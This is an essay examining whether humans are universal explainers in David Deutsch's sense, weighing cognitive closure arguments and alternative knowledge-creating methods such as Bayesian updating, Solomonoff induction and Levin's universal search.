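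Given unlimited time, producing an explanation is easier than recognizing it. A simple program could print every string of 1,000 characters made from the 26 letters and a space. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ of these, or about 10¹⁴³¹, and they include a summary of every theory that can be summarized in English at that length. But the program couldn't identify those summaries. A universal explainer must also be able to understand a good explanation and distinguish it from the other strings, and the universality of computation doesn't establish that people can always do this.

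Deutsch often distinguishes the universality of explanation from the universality of computation. In *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), a conversation with Naval, he said that people miss the "universality of explanation" because they haven't even understood the universality of computation, which he treats as a preliminary. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a debate hosted by Walker, the psychologist Steven Pinker objected that nobody would get a thinking machine just by building a universal one. Deutsch agreed, saying that such a machine mainly lacks knowledge, and that somebody has to create the knowledge to write the program. In *Creative blocks*, his 2012 essay on AGI for the magazine Aeon, he wrote that what distinguishes human brains can't be specified in the way that other attributes of programs can.

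He was less careful with Harris. Asked why the chicken was a bad comparison, he cited the universality of computation, since explanations are information and there is only one way to process information. But he then said that the chicken's neurons are probably fast enough, while it certainly has too little memory and also lacks the right knowledge, such as how to learn a language. He thought a chimpanzee lacks only the knowledge, which nobody could give it without surgery.

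If chimpanzees can't do physics because they lack the software, then missing software can put explanations permanently out of a creature's reach, even when its hardware is adequate. Rees can use this concession to restate his suggestion without any hint of the supernatural. Perhaps people also lack some software, can't write it themselves, and would need a surgeon who already had it.

Deutsch's general principle does not show that humans can understand everything that can be understood. He told Harris that any transformation of matter is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable given the right knowledge. Coming to understand something is a transformation of a brain, so if physics permits it, the right knowledge would bring it about. But this is equally true of chimpanzees, which will never get that knowledge.

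The most natural argument that people are different is their record. They evolved to find food and get along with one another, yet they have explained stars, heredity and the insides of atoms, none of which mattered to survival on the savannah. That record is hard to dismiss, but Deutsch can't use it as evidence because he rejects the inference from past success to future success.

### Cognitive closure

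Several philosophers and scientists have argued that human understanding does have such limits, and they offer the explanation that Deutsch demands. In the 1970s, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. One of his examples is a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered fork. Chomsky argued that a mind's abilities and its limits have the same source. Children learn a language from scattered evidence because their brains favour certain kinds of grammar, and the same bias prevents them from learning other kinds.

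Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind has a definite structure, which makes some hypotheses easier for it to form than others and may make some impossible. If the truth about a subject is among the hypotheses we can't form, no amount of testing will help, because nobody will ever propose it. Fodor's argument doesn't depend on identifying which subjects these are.

Colin McGinn did name one. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to that property. He then argued that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain explains consciousness:

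1. Some natural property of the brain explains how it produces consciousness.
2. People can't find this property by introspection, which acquaints them with their experiences but not with their brains.
3. They can't find it by looking at brains, because perception presents only things arranged in space, and no such arrangement makes it clear why there is experience.
4. They can't infer it from what they observe in brains, because explaining physical observations only ever calls for more physical concepts.

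McGinn thought the property might be quite simple, and that a differently built mind might find it obvious. Nothing in his account is supernatural.

Anyone who accepts Popper's view of knowledge will object to the fourth step. On that view, people guess at theories rather than derive them from observations, so their concepts needn't resemble anything they have observed. Physicists have a concept of curved spacetime, for example, though nobody has perceived it. Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry made a related reply in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), arguing that although physicists can't picture what quantum theory describes, they can still work out and test its implications with mathematics, instruments and analogies.

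Daniel Dennett gave two further replies in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). First, he argued that animals that can't understand an answer can't understand the question either. A monkey isn't baffled by electrons, but people do ask about consciousness, so animals are poor evidence that a mind can pose a question whose answer it could never grasp. Second, he used Chomsky's own linguistics against him. People can in principle understand endlessly many English sentences, and the set of all possible books includes the best account of consciousness in short, grammatical English sentences. Dennett asked which of those sentences we would be unable to understand.

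Dennett's book is a good challenge, but a reader can follow every sentence of a proof and still not see why the theorem is true. The answer might also depend on a concept that English has no words for and that people couldn't learn from a definition. His point about monkeys doesn't answer Fodor's argument, since the worst blind spots would be the questions that never occur to anyone.

Deutsch would answer Fodor that people can criticise and replace the ideas they were born with. He gave Harris the example of parachuting, in which people turn an inborn fear of heights into a source of fun. Linguistics, Chomsky's own subject, provides another example. Linguists can describe grammars that no child would pick up naturally, such as one that forms questions by reversing the word order, and adults can learn to apply the rule as a puzzle. So general reasoning can overcome at least some of the limits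 of a specialised faculty. The two sides disagree about whether it can overcome its own limits, and no experiment could settle this in Deutsch's favour. He told Patel that his view is philosophical and that no experiment could prove it wrong.

### The ant and its notebooks

Deutsch's reply to Rees relies heavily on pencil and paper, and the essayist Gwern Branwen doubts that they can support the argument. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern imagines an ant with billions of years and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant might in some sense come to understand human civilisation, but the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant. Gwern also asks how the ant would have learned to use them well.

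The second objection is less troubling for people than for ants, because people can record information in notebooks and use it later. The first is harder to answer, because someone could carry out every step of a procedure on paper without understanding what it was about, like the man in Searle's Chinese room.

Ordinary cases suggest that people can understand something without holding all of it in mind. Someone who multiplies two 50-digit numbers on paper can't keep track of all the digits mentally, but understands multiplication and could explain why each step is there. An explanation is usually much shorter than the facts it explains, and people can divide a long one into parts, understand each part, and then work with a summary of it. If every explanation can be divided this way, written notes only store what the person has already understood.

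Humans may be unable to understand some patterns that involve many variables at once. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on the values of others, so they had to consider all the variables together. People did worse with four variables than with three, and no better than chance with five. They could presumably have worked out the five-variable answers step by step with pencil and paper, but they still might not have understood the pattern the way they understood the one with three.

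Deutsch would treat this as a shortage of memory and add more, eventually with implants. If the implant became part of someone's thinking, it would be fair to say that the person understood. But the more of the thinking the implant does, the more the original person resembles the ant. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it constantly enough. That would support Deutsch's claim, but it might also mean that a person who relied on a far more capable machine counted as understanding whatever the machine understood.

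Experimenters could test part of this by taking the notebook away and asking the person to apply the explanation to a new case, find a planted error, or say what would go wrong if one detail were different. Someone who passed would have understood the explanation by any reasonable standard. If the person could pass only with the notebook, it would remain unclear whether the person or the notebook was responsible for the success.

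### Do all people have the same range?

If humans are universal explainers, then presumably nearly every individual human is one. Patel challenged Deutsch on this point, citing the National Adult Literacy Survey, in which 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level. He said these people could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have created the theory of quantum computing.

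Patel's description was too bleak. According to the survey's 1993 report, many adults at that level could total a deposit slip, and a quarter of them were immigrants who may still have been learning English. His question still needs an answer, though, and Deutsch's was yes. He accepts that severe brain damage can put explanations out of reach, but thinks that a deficit shared by a quarter of the population must be one of software. He compared it to Brett Hall not speaking Mandarin. Hall would like to speak it and has the brain for it, but doesn't want to enough to learn it. Others may need to learn a whole culture of logic and argument before they can understand quantum computing.

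Patel replied that the test scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8, which he thought suggested that hardware was the cause. Deutsch answered that something nobody had measured might be responsible, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. If the treatment depended on the child's appearance, identical twins would get similar treatment wherever they grew up. He also said that genes can supply software, which people can later change.

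The appearance theory is at least testable. The psychologist Nancy Segal studied pairs of unrelated people who look alike, and reported in 2013 that their personalities were hardly more similar than those of strangers. She didn't test their intelligence, but the result counts against the idea that looking alike makes people think and behave alike. Pinker told Walker that researchers also compare identical with fraternal twins, compare adopted with biological siblings, and look for statistical links between traits and the genome. He said that genes matter for practically every measurable psychological trait, but granted that genes may act indirectly, for example by leading a clever child to spend more time in libraries.

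Some evidence also supports Deutsch. The political scientist James Flynn documented that average intelligence test scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, which is too fast for genetic change to explain. When Harris asked Deutsch to imagine a world in which nobody could begin to follow Turing, he replied that this had been the human condition for almost all of our history, because people's cultures kept them from using the capacity they had.

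When Walker asked whether the heritability of behaviour would constrain his idea of universal explainers, Deutsch said, "It would if it was true." He may have conceded more than he needed to, because test scores mostly reflect efficiency, not the range of what a person can understand. Genes could make one person learn ten times more slowly than another without making any explanation impossible for them to understand. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) criticises Deutsch for confusing universality in theory with performance in practice, like someone who calls all computers equally capable because they are all universal. That is a fair criticism of anyone who infers that people are equally intelligent, but it doesn't refute the claim about the range of what people can understand.

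Evidence against equal range would have to come from people who never understood something, however long and well they were taught. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel observed that someone with a permanent mental age of nine can't come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem, and he imagined a world of only such people, in which these truths would hold although nobody could grasp them. Deutsch would probably attribute their difficulty to damaged hardware. For anyone else, a teacher could refute the claim that they can't learn a particular theory by teaching it to them. A failed attempt would prove little, since Deutsch could always say that the pupil needed more time, a better teacher or a stronger wish to learn.

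### The cat and the door handle

Patel also asked about a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps at a door handle to open the door, without having seen another cat do it. This looks like a guess followed by a test. If so, creativity comes in limited forms, and the human form might be limited too.

Deutsch said the cat needs no creativity, only a very sophisticated inborn program. A wolf chasing a rabbit runs through a pattern of trees that no wolf has ever seen, and its genes contain the knowledge of how to turn what it sees into suitable movements. Another wolf with the same program would do the same thing in the same circumstances. A program that gets a cat onto branches might also get it onto handles. But he said a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself about, because it has no notion of making things temporarily worse to get out.

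Biologists can test this by giving animals problems their ancestors never faced, and the results so far are mixed. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube, apparently through sudden insight. Christian Rutz and colleagues reported in 2016 that wild-caught crows of the same species routinely bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have been applying an old behavior to a new material, as Deutsch would expect. But in 2009 Christopher Bird and Nathan Emery found that captive rooks also made hooks out of wire, and rooks aren't known to use tools in the wild.

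Deutsch could say that rooks have an even more general inborn program. But he could say this about any clever behaviour, so by his own standard the explanation is easy to vary. To rule out a limited form of creativity, he would need to specify in advance something an inborn program couldn't do. He gave Patel the example of storytelling. People round a campfire can tell one another about a wolf that nearly ate them, while animals can only act out the chase. No animal is known to tell stories, which fits the idea that humans made a jump but doesn't show how far it took them.

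## Are there other ways to create knowledge than conjecture and criticism?

Deutsch, following Popper, denies that other minds could reach the explanations people reach by any method other than conjecture and criticism. The main alternatives are induction, Bayesian updating, Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, and evolution. They differ in their inputs, processes and outputs.

### Induction

In induction, a person generalises from observations to a universal law. For example, someone who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are white.

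Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, argued that no number of white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. Justifying it requires a principle for when we may generalise. That principle can't be a truth of logic, or there would be no problem of induction. If people learned it from experience, they generalised from past cases, so they need a second principle to justify the first, and so on without end. Popper thought that calling the conclusion merely probable didn't help, because that claim would need a principle of its own.

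Even someone who doesn't care about justification has to decide what to generalise. The numbers 1, 2, 3 fit the formula n, which gives 4 next, but they fit n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3) just as well, which gives 10. Miller, in *Machine Guessing*, concludes that "induction" is at best a label for innumerable unrelated ways of generalising. He thinks people bring their categories with them, as guesses or inherited expectations, and that experience can only rule guesses out.

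In his Aeon essay, Deutsch recalled seeing thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, yet he wasn't surprised when it began with 20. A statistician could answer that Deutsch had also seen page numbers go from 199 to 200, and that a good method would use both observations. That is fair, but the method would still need some basis for treating years like page numbers.

Programs can nevertheless find laws in data. In the late 1970s Pat Langley wrote BACON, which rediscovered Kepler's third law from the planets' distances from the sun, D, and their orbital periods, P. If two quantities rose together, BACON computed their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it computed their product. D and P rise together, so it computed D/P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplied D/P by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplied these two to get D³/P², which is the same for every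 planet. In units of the Earth's distance and year, Jupiter's value is 5.2³/11.86², or 1.00.

Popper could accept all of this. Langley had guessed that ratios and products were worth trying, and astronomers had already identified distance and period as the quantities that mattered. BACON then tried three candidates and rejected two. The law it found describes how planets move, but Newton's theory of gravity is needed to explain why.

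Popper's account is less convincing about practical decisions. He calls a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", but doesn't claim that it is more probable. An engineer designing a bridge uses well-tested mechanics and presumably expects it to work tomorrow. Wesley Salmon argued that a theory's record can guide this choice only if past success is some evidence about the future, which is induction. Miller replies that a rational choice doesn't need a justification, only a theory that has survived criticism better than its rivals. Most engineers would still want to know why surviving past criticism is a reason to rely on a theory now.

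### Bayesian updating

Bayesians give up certainty and work with probabilities. A list of hypotheses goes in, each with a probability, and new evidence changes those probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. The result, P(H | E), is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

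Suppose an astronomer in 1900 has three explanations of Mercury's orbit: the planet Vulcan, a cloud of dust near the sun, and Hall's altered exponent. She gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Observers then search for Vulcan and see nothing. If Vulcan existed, they would have had a 0.2 chance of missing it; under the other two explanations, they would be certain to see nothing. (All of these figures are invented.) The overall probability of a blank search is 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.52. Dividing each term by 0.52 gives new probabilities of about 0.23 for Vulcan, 0.58 for the dust and 0.19 for Hall's exponent.

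| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of a blank search | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Dust | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Altered exponent | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

A second blank search would lower Vulcan's probability to about 0.06. Updating like this is a sensible way to weigh evidence, but general relativity isn't on the list of hypotheses, and no number of searches would add it. Deutsch's first objection is that updating can adjust guesses or choose among them but can't create a new one.

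The astronomer could reserve some probability for "something else". If all three of her explanations fit the evidence badly, the reserve would grow, and she would know she needed a new idea. But she couldn't calculate how well a theory that nobody has stated fits the evidence, and she couldn't work out from the reserve what the theory was.

Deutsch also thinks that probability is the wrong goal for science. He points out in *Simple refutation of the 'Bayesian' philosophy of science* that "the sun is powered by nuclear fusion" is an explanation, while "the sun is not powered by nuclear fusion" explains nothing. Yet if one has probability q, the other must have probability 1 − q. General relativity and quantum theory contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, but physicists are much better off with both than with neither. A Bayesian can reply that probability measures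 how likely a theory is to be true, and that how much it explains is a separate matter. The argument therefore succeeds against people who think science aims only to raise our confidence in true theories. It gives no reason to stop using Bayes' rule, and Deutsch accepts Bayes' theorem.

A more technical objection comes from a theorem that Popper and Miller published in the 1980s, which Deutsch defended in an interview with Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*. Suppose someone rolls a die, and the hypothesis is that it shows a six. Learning that the number is even raises the probability from 1/6 to 1/3, which looks like support. Popper and Miller split the hypothesis into two claims that together amount to it:

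- The number is even or a six. This follows from the evidence, so its probability rises to 1.
- The number is odd or a six. Four of the six faces made this true at first, but of the three even faces only one does, so its probability falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

Karl Popper and David Miller split a hypothesis into two claims. The first is that the hypothesis or the evidence is true, or both, which follows from the evidence. The second is that if the evidence is true, so is the hypothesis. They took the second claim to be the part of the hypothesis that goes beyond the evidence, and proved that the evidence never raises its probability. They concluded that apparent inductive support is only deduction.

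The example also suggests what is wrong with the argument. "Odd or a six" became less probable because the evidence ruled out the odd numbers, and few people would call that claim the part of "six" that goes beyond "even". *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) treats the result as a known oddity of probability "in fancy dress", namely that evidence can make a claim more probable while making something it implies less probable. Deutsch's first objection doesn't depend on the theorem and is much stronger.

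### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Solomonoff proposed a method that avoids this objection by putting every computable hypothesis on the list from the start.

A string of 0s and 1s, x, goes in, such as a record of Mercury's positions. Imagine giving a universal computer a program written by tossing a coin for each digit. Any particular program of 10 digits has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the computer's output will begin with x:

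M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out programs that only add useless digits to the end of a shorter program. The result is a probability for each possible next digit. For example, the probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose that only three programs reproduce the data so far, with lengths of 10, 13 and 20 digits. Their weights are in the ratio 1,024 : 128 : 1. If the shortest predicts 0 and the others predict 1, the probability of 0 is 1,024/1,153, or 89 per cent. If a 1 then appears, the shortest program is ruled out, and the 13-digit program has 99 per cent of the remaining weight.

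*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) argues that universal induction formally solves the problem of new hypotheses. When a scientist thinks of a new theory, it gets a weight based on its length as a program, as if it had been on the list of hypotheses all along. The method also penalises patching a theory to fit the data, because each patch makes the program longer.

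The main result about M is an inequality, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* describes as the central ingredient in proving that M's predictions converge on the truth:

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x)

Here μ is the process that produces the data. It may involve chance but must be computable. μ(x) is the probability that it produces x, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for it. The inequality holds because M is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weighted sum over all such processes. One term in the sum is μ(x) with weight 2^(−K(μ)), and the sum can't be smaller than that term because all the terms are positive.

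Suppose the process involves no chance and its shortest program has 1,000 digits. Then M gives the true sequence a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, however long the sequence gets. That probability is the product of the probabilities M gives to each correct digit, so M can't keep giving correct digits a low probability. Taking logarithms shows that the gaps between these probabilities and 1 add up to at most 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. Over a million digits, the average gap is less than 0.0007. Rathmanner and Hutter mention a sequence made of every 74th binary digit of π, whose pattern M would eventually learn.

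Nobody can compute M exactly. That would require knowing which programs ever produce x, and because of the halting problem, no method can always tell whether a program that is still running will eventually do so. A computer can run more programs for longer and add each one's weight when it produces x. The total rises towards M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. Other versions, such as Leonid Levin's, penalize programs for longer running times and are computable.

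However, every computable prediction method fails on some computable sequences. Given any such method, a programmer can write a program that computes the method's next prediction and outputs the opposite digit, so the method gets every digit wrong. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) concludes that any statistical procedure used in practice must make infinitely many errors on some sequences.

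M also depends on the choice of universal computer. On one machine, the shortest program that prints ten 0s may go on printing 0s forever, while on another it may switch to 1s. Solomonoff's defenders reply that the choice eventually stops mattering, because all versions of M come to agree as data accumulates. They answer the complaint that M isn't computable by saying that computable methods can approximate it. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that these replies conflict, because the computable approximations don't always come to agree.

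Language models may be approximations of this kind. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they are, while the title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) denies it. Either way, an approximation that is good on average may predict badly in the environments that matter. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) considered a predictor whose overall performance is within η bits of the ideal. Averaged over all environments, with simple ones counting more, its extra error is at most about η. In one particular environment μ, the extra error can be as large as η × 2^(K(μ)), up to a constant factor, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest description of μ. If η is a millionth of a bit and K(μ) is 30, that comes to about 1,000. For example, a predictor that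 guesses at random after a very rare opening sequence loses almost nothing on average, but does terribly in an environment that always begins with that sequence. Problems that need a new theory may often be of this rare kind.

Rathmanner and Hutter say that, from a purely utilitarian point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. Deutsch disagrees. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), he imagined an oracle that could predict the result of any experiment but explained nothing. It could tell engineers that their spaceship would explode, but not why or how to fix it. The oracle would still be very useful, because they could submit thousands of designs and keep the best, but they would have to think of the designs themselves.

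The shortest surviving program in M might sometimes be an explanation, but short programs aren't always explanatory. If the only data were Mercury's orbit, Hall's exponent might well rank above general relativity, since changing one number in Newton's law takes far fewer symbols than writing out Einstein's equations. More data would reverse that ranking. Two programs can also make identical predictions while describing quite different worlds, and M can then rank them only by length.

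### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in the 1990s, seem to rule out any general method of learning. According to these theorems, all learning algorithms do equally well on cases they haven't seen, averaged over every possible set of data. Suppose someone has seen 000 and has to predict the next digit. The full sequence could be 0000 or 0001. Predicting 0 is right for one of these and wrong for the other, and so is predicting 1.

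It follows that no method, including conjecture and criticism, is better than the others in every possible world. In a world of pure noise, people could criticise their theories for ever without finding a better one.

Some methods could still work better than others in our world. Nearly all the data sets in the average are noise. Of all strings of 1,000 binary digits, fewer than one in a million can come from a program shorter than 980 digits. Rathmanner and Hutter call it absurd to treat a noisy string as no less likely than an orderly one. Nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next is as likely to be white as black. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that the world is full of structure and that a learner can exploit it without knowing in advance what kind it is. David Hume would have asked how they know that the structure will last. Popper's followers can answer more easily because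 they can treat the world's orderliness as a conjecture.

### Evolution and blind variation

Evolution created knowledge long before anyone could think. Genes mutate, better-adapted organisms leave more offspring, and adaptations such as eyes evolve. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works in the same way, by blind variation and selective retention. This process needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of keeping the ones selected. By "blind" Campbell meant that thinkers don't know in advance which variations will succeed. The variations don't have to be random. For example, someone who doesn't know which key on a ring opens a door can try them one after another.

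Psychologists still disagree about whether human guesses are blind. Robert Sternberg objected that experts have a good idea of what is worth trying. Dean Simonton, Campbell's main defender, studied Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* and found that they didn't progress steadily towards the final painting, as they should have if he had known what he was aiming for. Robert Weisberg studied the same sketches and concluded that Picasso had the basic composition from the start.

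Le Verrier's predictions of two planets suggest that both sides are partly right. He predicted Neptune through long calculations, which were hardly blind guessing, but much the same reasoning led him to predict Vulcan, which doesn't exist. His knowledge greatly narrowed the search, but beyond that he couldn't tell a good guess from a bad one. Campbell thought people had acquired such knowledge through earlier rounds of blind trial. Miller agrees that any rule for producing good guesses must itself have begun as a guess.

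Deutsch accepts that evolution and thought both work by variation and selection, but he thinks they differ in more than speed. As in his campfire example, evolution can cross a gap only if every small step leaves a living organism, but explanations don't have this limit. In *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), a conversation with Naval, he gave the example of an engineer who proposes in one sentence that an aeroplane should have a one-piece tailplane. Other engineers can criticise the idea without building anything, but someone who had to change the old design into the new one by tiny steps would probably produce a series of aeroplanes that couldn't fly.

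Deutsch's favourite example, deflecting asteroids, illustrates a second limit on evolution. No species will ever evolve to do this, because large asteroids hit the Earth only once every few million years, and an organism with a partial defence would gain nothing from it in the meantime. People can prepare for an impact that nobody has ever seen because they can explain how asteroids move.

Evolution has some ways around the first limit. When a gene is duplicated, one copy can change freely while the other keeps its original function. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew. Such routes help only occasionally, so Deutsch's contrast holds for living things, but it is a weaker objection to variation and selection in general. A computer program that evolves designs doesn't have to keep them alive, and its programmer can make it retain poor designs for a thousand generations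 in case they lead to better ones. But the programmer must still give it a way to score the designs, and scoring a defence against asteroids requires a theory of how asteroids move.

### Rivals or special cases?

Several of these methods look like forms of conjecture and criticism. In Solomonoff's theory, every program is a guess, and the data eliminate the wrong ones. *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) makes a similar claim about statistical learning, on the grounds that its algorithms repeatedly propose and reject models.

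Others use the word "induction" in a modest sense. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes machine learning as automated induction that has to be combined with experimental tests. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) argues that Baconian induction, which would derive justified theories from observations, doesn't exist. The paper accepts that statistical induction exists, but says it yields only useful rules of thumb, without justification or explanatory theories. If that is right, the success of machine learning doesn't refute Popper.

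The training of neural networks is harder to describe as conjecture and criticism. The training program uses each error to calculate which way to adjust every one of the network's weights, possibly billions of them, rather than guessing many adjustments and discarding most. Almost any process of gradual improvement would count as conjecture and criticism if we called each setting of the weights a conjecture and each error a criticism. The claim that knowledge grows only in this way would then be true, but it would have very little content and, by Deutsch's standard, be too easy to vary.

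Deutsch uses "conjecture and criticism" in a narrower sense, in which the conjectures are explanations and the criticism includes argument as well as measurement. The other methods are different in that sense, and the claim that none of them could produce an explanation is a bold one. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (2024) defends his position. But Popper's argument doesn't establish the claim. He showed that observations can't justify a theory, which leaves open how anyone, or anything, might come up with one. He said there was no logical method of having new ideas, and he left their origin to psychologists.

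The clearest remaining difference is in the standards for judging ideas. Bayes' rule, Solomonoff's M and natural selection each apply a fixed standard, whereas Deutsch holds that thinkers revise their objectives as they go. Physicists did this with gravity. Many of Newton's contemporaries rejected his theory because they thought one body could move another only by touching it, but later physicists dropped that requirement because the theory was so good. A program could also revise its standards, but it would need a way to tell better standards from worse ones, and neither Popper nor Deutsch has given a procedure by which people do that.

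## Could a more powerful process than conjecture and criticism exist?

Even if people have found every explanation so far by guessing and criticising, there might be a better process that nobody has thought of yet. Deutsch denies this. His argument, put together from several books and interviews, runs as follows:

1. Any process that creates knowledge takes place in a physical system, so a universal computer could carry it out.
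2. People can build and program universal computers, so they could use the process too.
3. If anyone could explain its results, people could follow the explanations, because people are universal explainers.
4. If nobody could explain them, the process would deal in something inexplicable, and believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural.

The first two steps show that people could adopt any better process, but they don't show that no better process exists. A runner can keep up with cyclists by buying a bicycle, but that doesn't make running as fast as cycling. When Deutsch told Patel that people could use any faster computer to speed up their own thinking, he was talking about hardware. His argument is reasonable there because faster thinking is still the same kind of thinking, whereas someone who adopts a different process has given up the old one.

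The third step assumes that people who can run a process will understand its output. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek asked whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² are all the same colour. Their program showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The proof takes up 200 terabytes. Another program can check it, and mathematicians understand how both programs work, but the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,824.

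Deutsch could say there may be no further reason to find. But if there is one, and only some other kind of mind could grasp it, the charge of supernaturalism fails here, as it did against Rees.

Deutsch's argument also leaves out efficiency. A process might reach the same theories people would eventually reach, but in a millionth of the steps. Computer scientists have proved theorems about this, at least for problems whose answers are easy to check.

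### Levin's universal search

The closest thing to a formal version of Deutsch's claim comes from the mathematician Leonid Levin's 1973 paper, *Universal Sequential Search Problems*. It considers problems whose answers may be hard to find but are quick to check, such as finding a proof of limited length or factoring a large number. Levin stated that every such problem has an algorithm as fast as any other, apart from a constant multiplier and a small added term. He later recalled that he got the idea from the way Kolmogorov and Solomonoff had used Turing's universal machine to measure information.

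The algorithm runs every possible program side by side and checks what each one prints. *Universal Search* (2003) describes a simple way to divide the time, with half going to the first program on a list, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. The first eight steps go to programs 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 and 4. The fourth program gets every sixteenth step, so it takes about 16 times as long as it would alone.

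Levin's search gives a program of l bits a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the time. To keep the fractions from adding up to more than 1, programmers use a code in which no program is the beginning of another. Each fraction is then the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for every bit. No series of tosses can produce two programs, so the total can't exceed 1.

Suppose a program of l bits, running alone, would find an answer and check it in t steps. After T steps of the whole search, that program has had 2⁻ˡ · T steps. It finishes when this equals t, which gives

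T = 2ˡ · t

Nobody has to know which program will work or why. If a 10-bit program needs 1,000 steps to find an answer, the search takes at most 1,024,000 steps, and fewer if another program finds an answer sooner.

Suppose a better process than conjecture and criticism exists, and a program of l bits carries it out. Universal search includes that program, so on checkable problems it is never more than about 2ˡ times slower than the better process, however large the problems get. In this sense plain generate and test is optimal up to a constant factor, but only because it runs the better process as one of its candidates.

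The constant factor in universal search can be enormous. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, warns that universal search may be extremely slow even on problems that a program of about 10 bytes solves quickly. Ten bytes are 80 bits, which gives a factor of 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. If the short program takes a second, universal search is guaranteed only to finish within nearly three million times the age of the universe.

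A cleverer way of sharing the time probably wouldn't help much. For any puzzle that has a solution, there is a program that simply contains the solution and prints it. This program is about as long as the solution and runs almost instantly. If the slowdown grew only like l² or l³, instead of 2ˡ, universal search would quickly solve every such puzzle. As Trevisan points out, P would then equal NP, so people could quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Whether P equals NP is still an open question.

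If P equaled NP, there might well be a more powerful process than guessing and checking. Aaronson recounts a 1956 letter in which Gödel imagined a machine that could find a proof of n symbols in a number of steps proportional to n or n². Gödel thought it could replace mathematicians' mental effort on yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. The machine would run an ordinary program and print ordinary proofs, so Deutsch's argument doesn't rule it out. When Aaronson wrote in 2011, nearly all complexity theorists assumed that P does not equal NP, but for mathematical reasons unrelated to the supernatural.

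### Hutter's refinement

Levin's search needs a quick way to check answers, and it multiplies the running time by a huge factor. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, avoids both drawbacks, at a price. Hutter starts from a program that solves the problem correctly but perhaps slowly, such as the textbook method for multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, which takes about 2n³ steps. His algorithm then does three things at once:

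- It spends 10 per cent of its time listing proofs, and looks for any which show that some other program always gives the same results within a stated time.
- It spends another 10 per cent calculating those stated times for the case in hand.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program currently has the best guarantee.

If a proof exists for some program p, then the total time on an input x is at most

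5 · t(x) + d · s(x) + c

Here t(x) is the time guaranteed for p, s(x) is the time needed to calculate that guarantee, and d and c don't depend on x. When the guarantee is quick to calculate, the factor of 5 is nearly all that matters for large enough inputs. Volker Strassen found a way to multiply the tables in time that grows as n^2.81. If there is a method that needs only about n² log n steps, and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm already runs at that rate on large enough tables, even though nobody has discovered the method.

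The drawback is c, the number of steps needed to find the proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c is more than 10³⁰². Hutter calls the bounds on these constants tremendous, and adds that the theorem doesn't help at all with poorly specified problems.

### What twenty bits are worth

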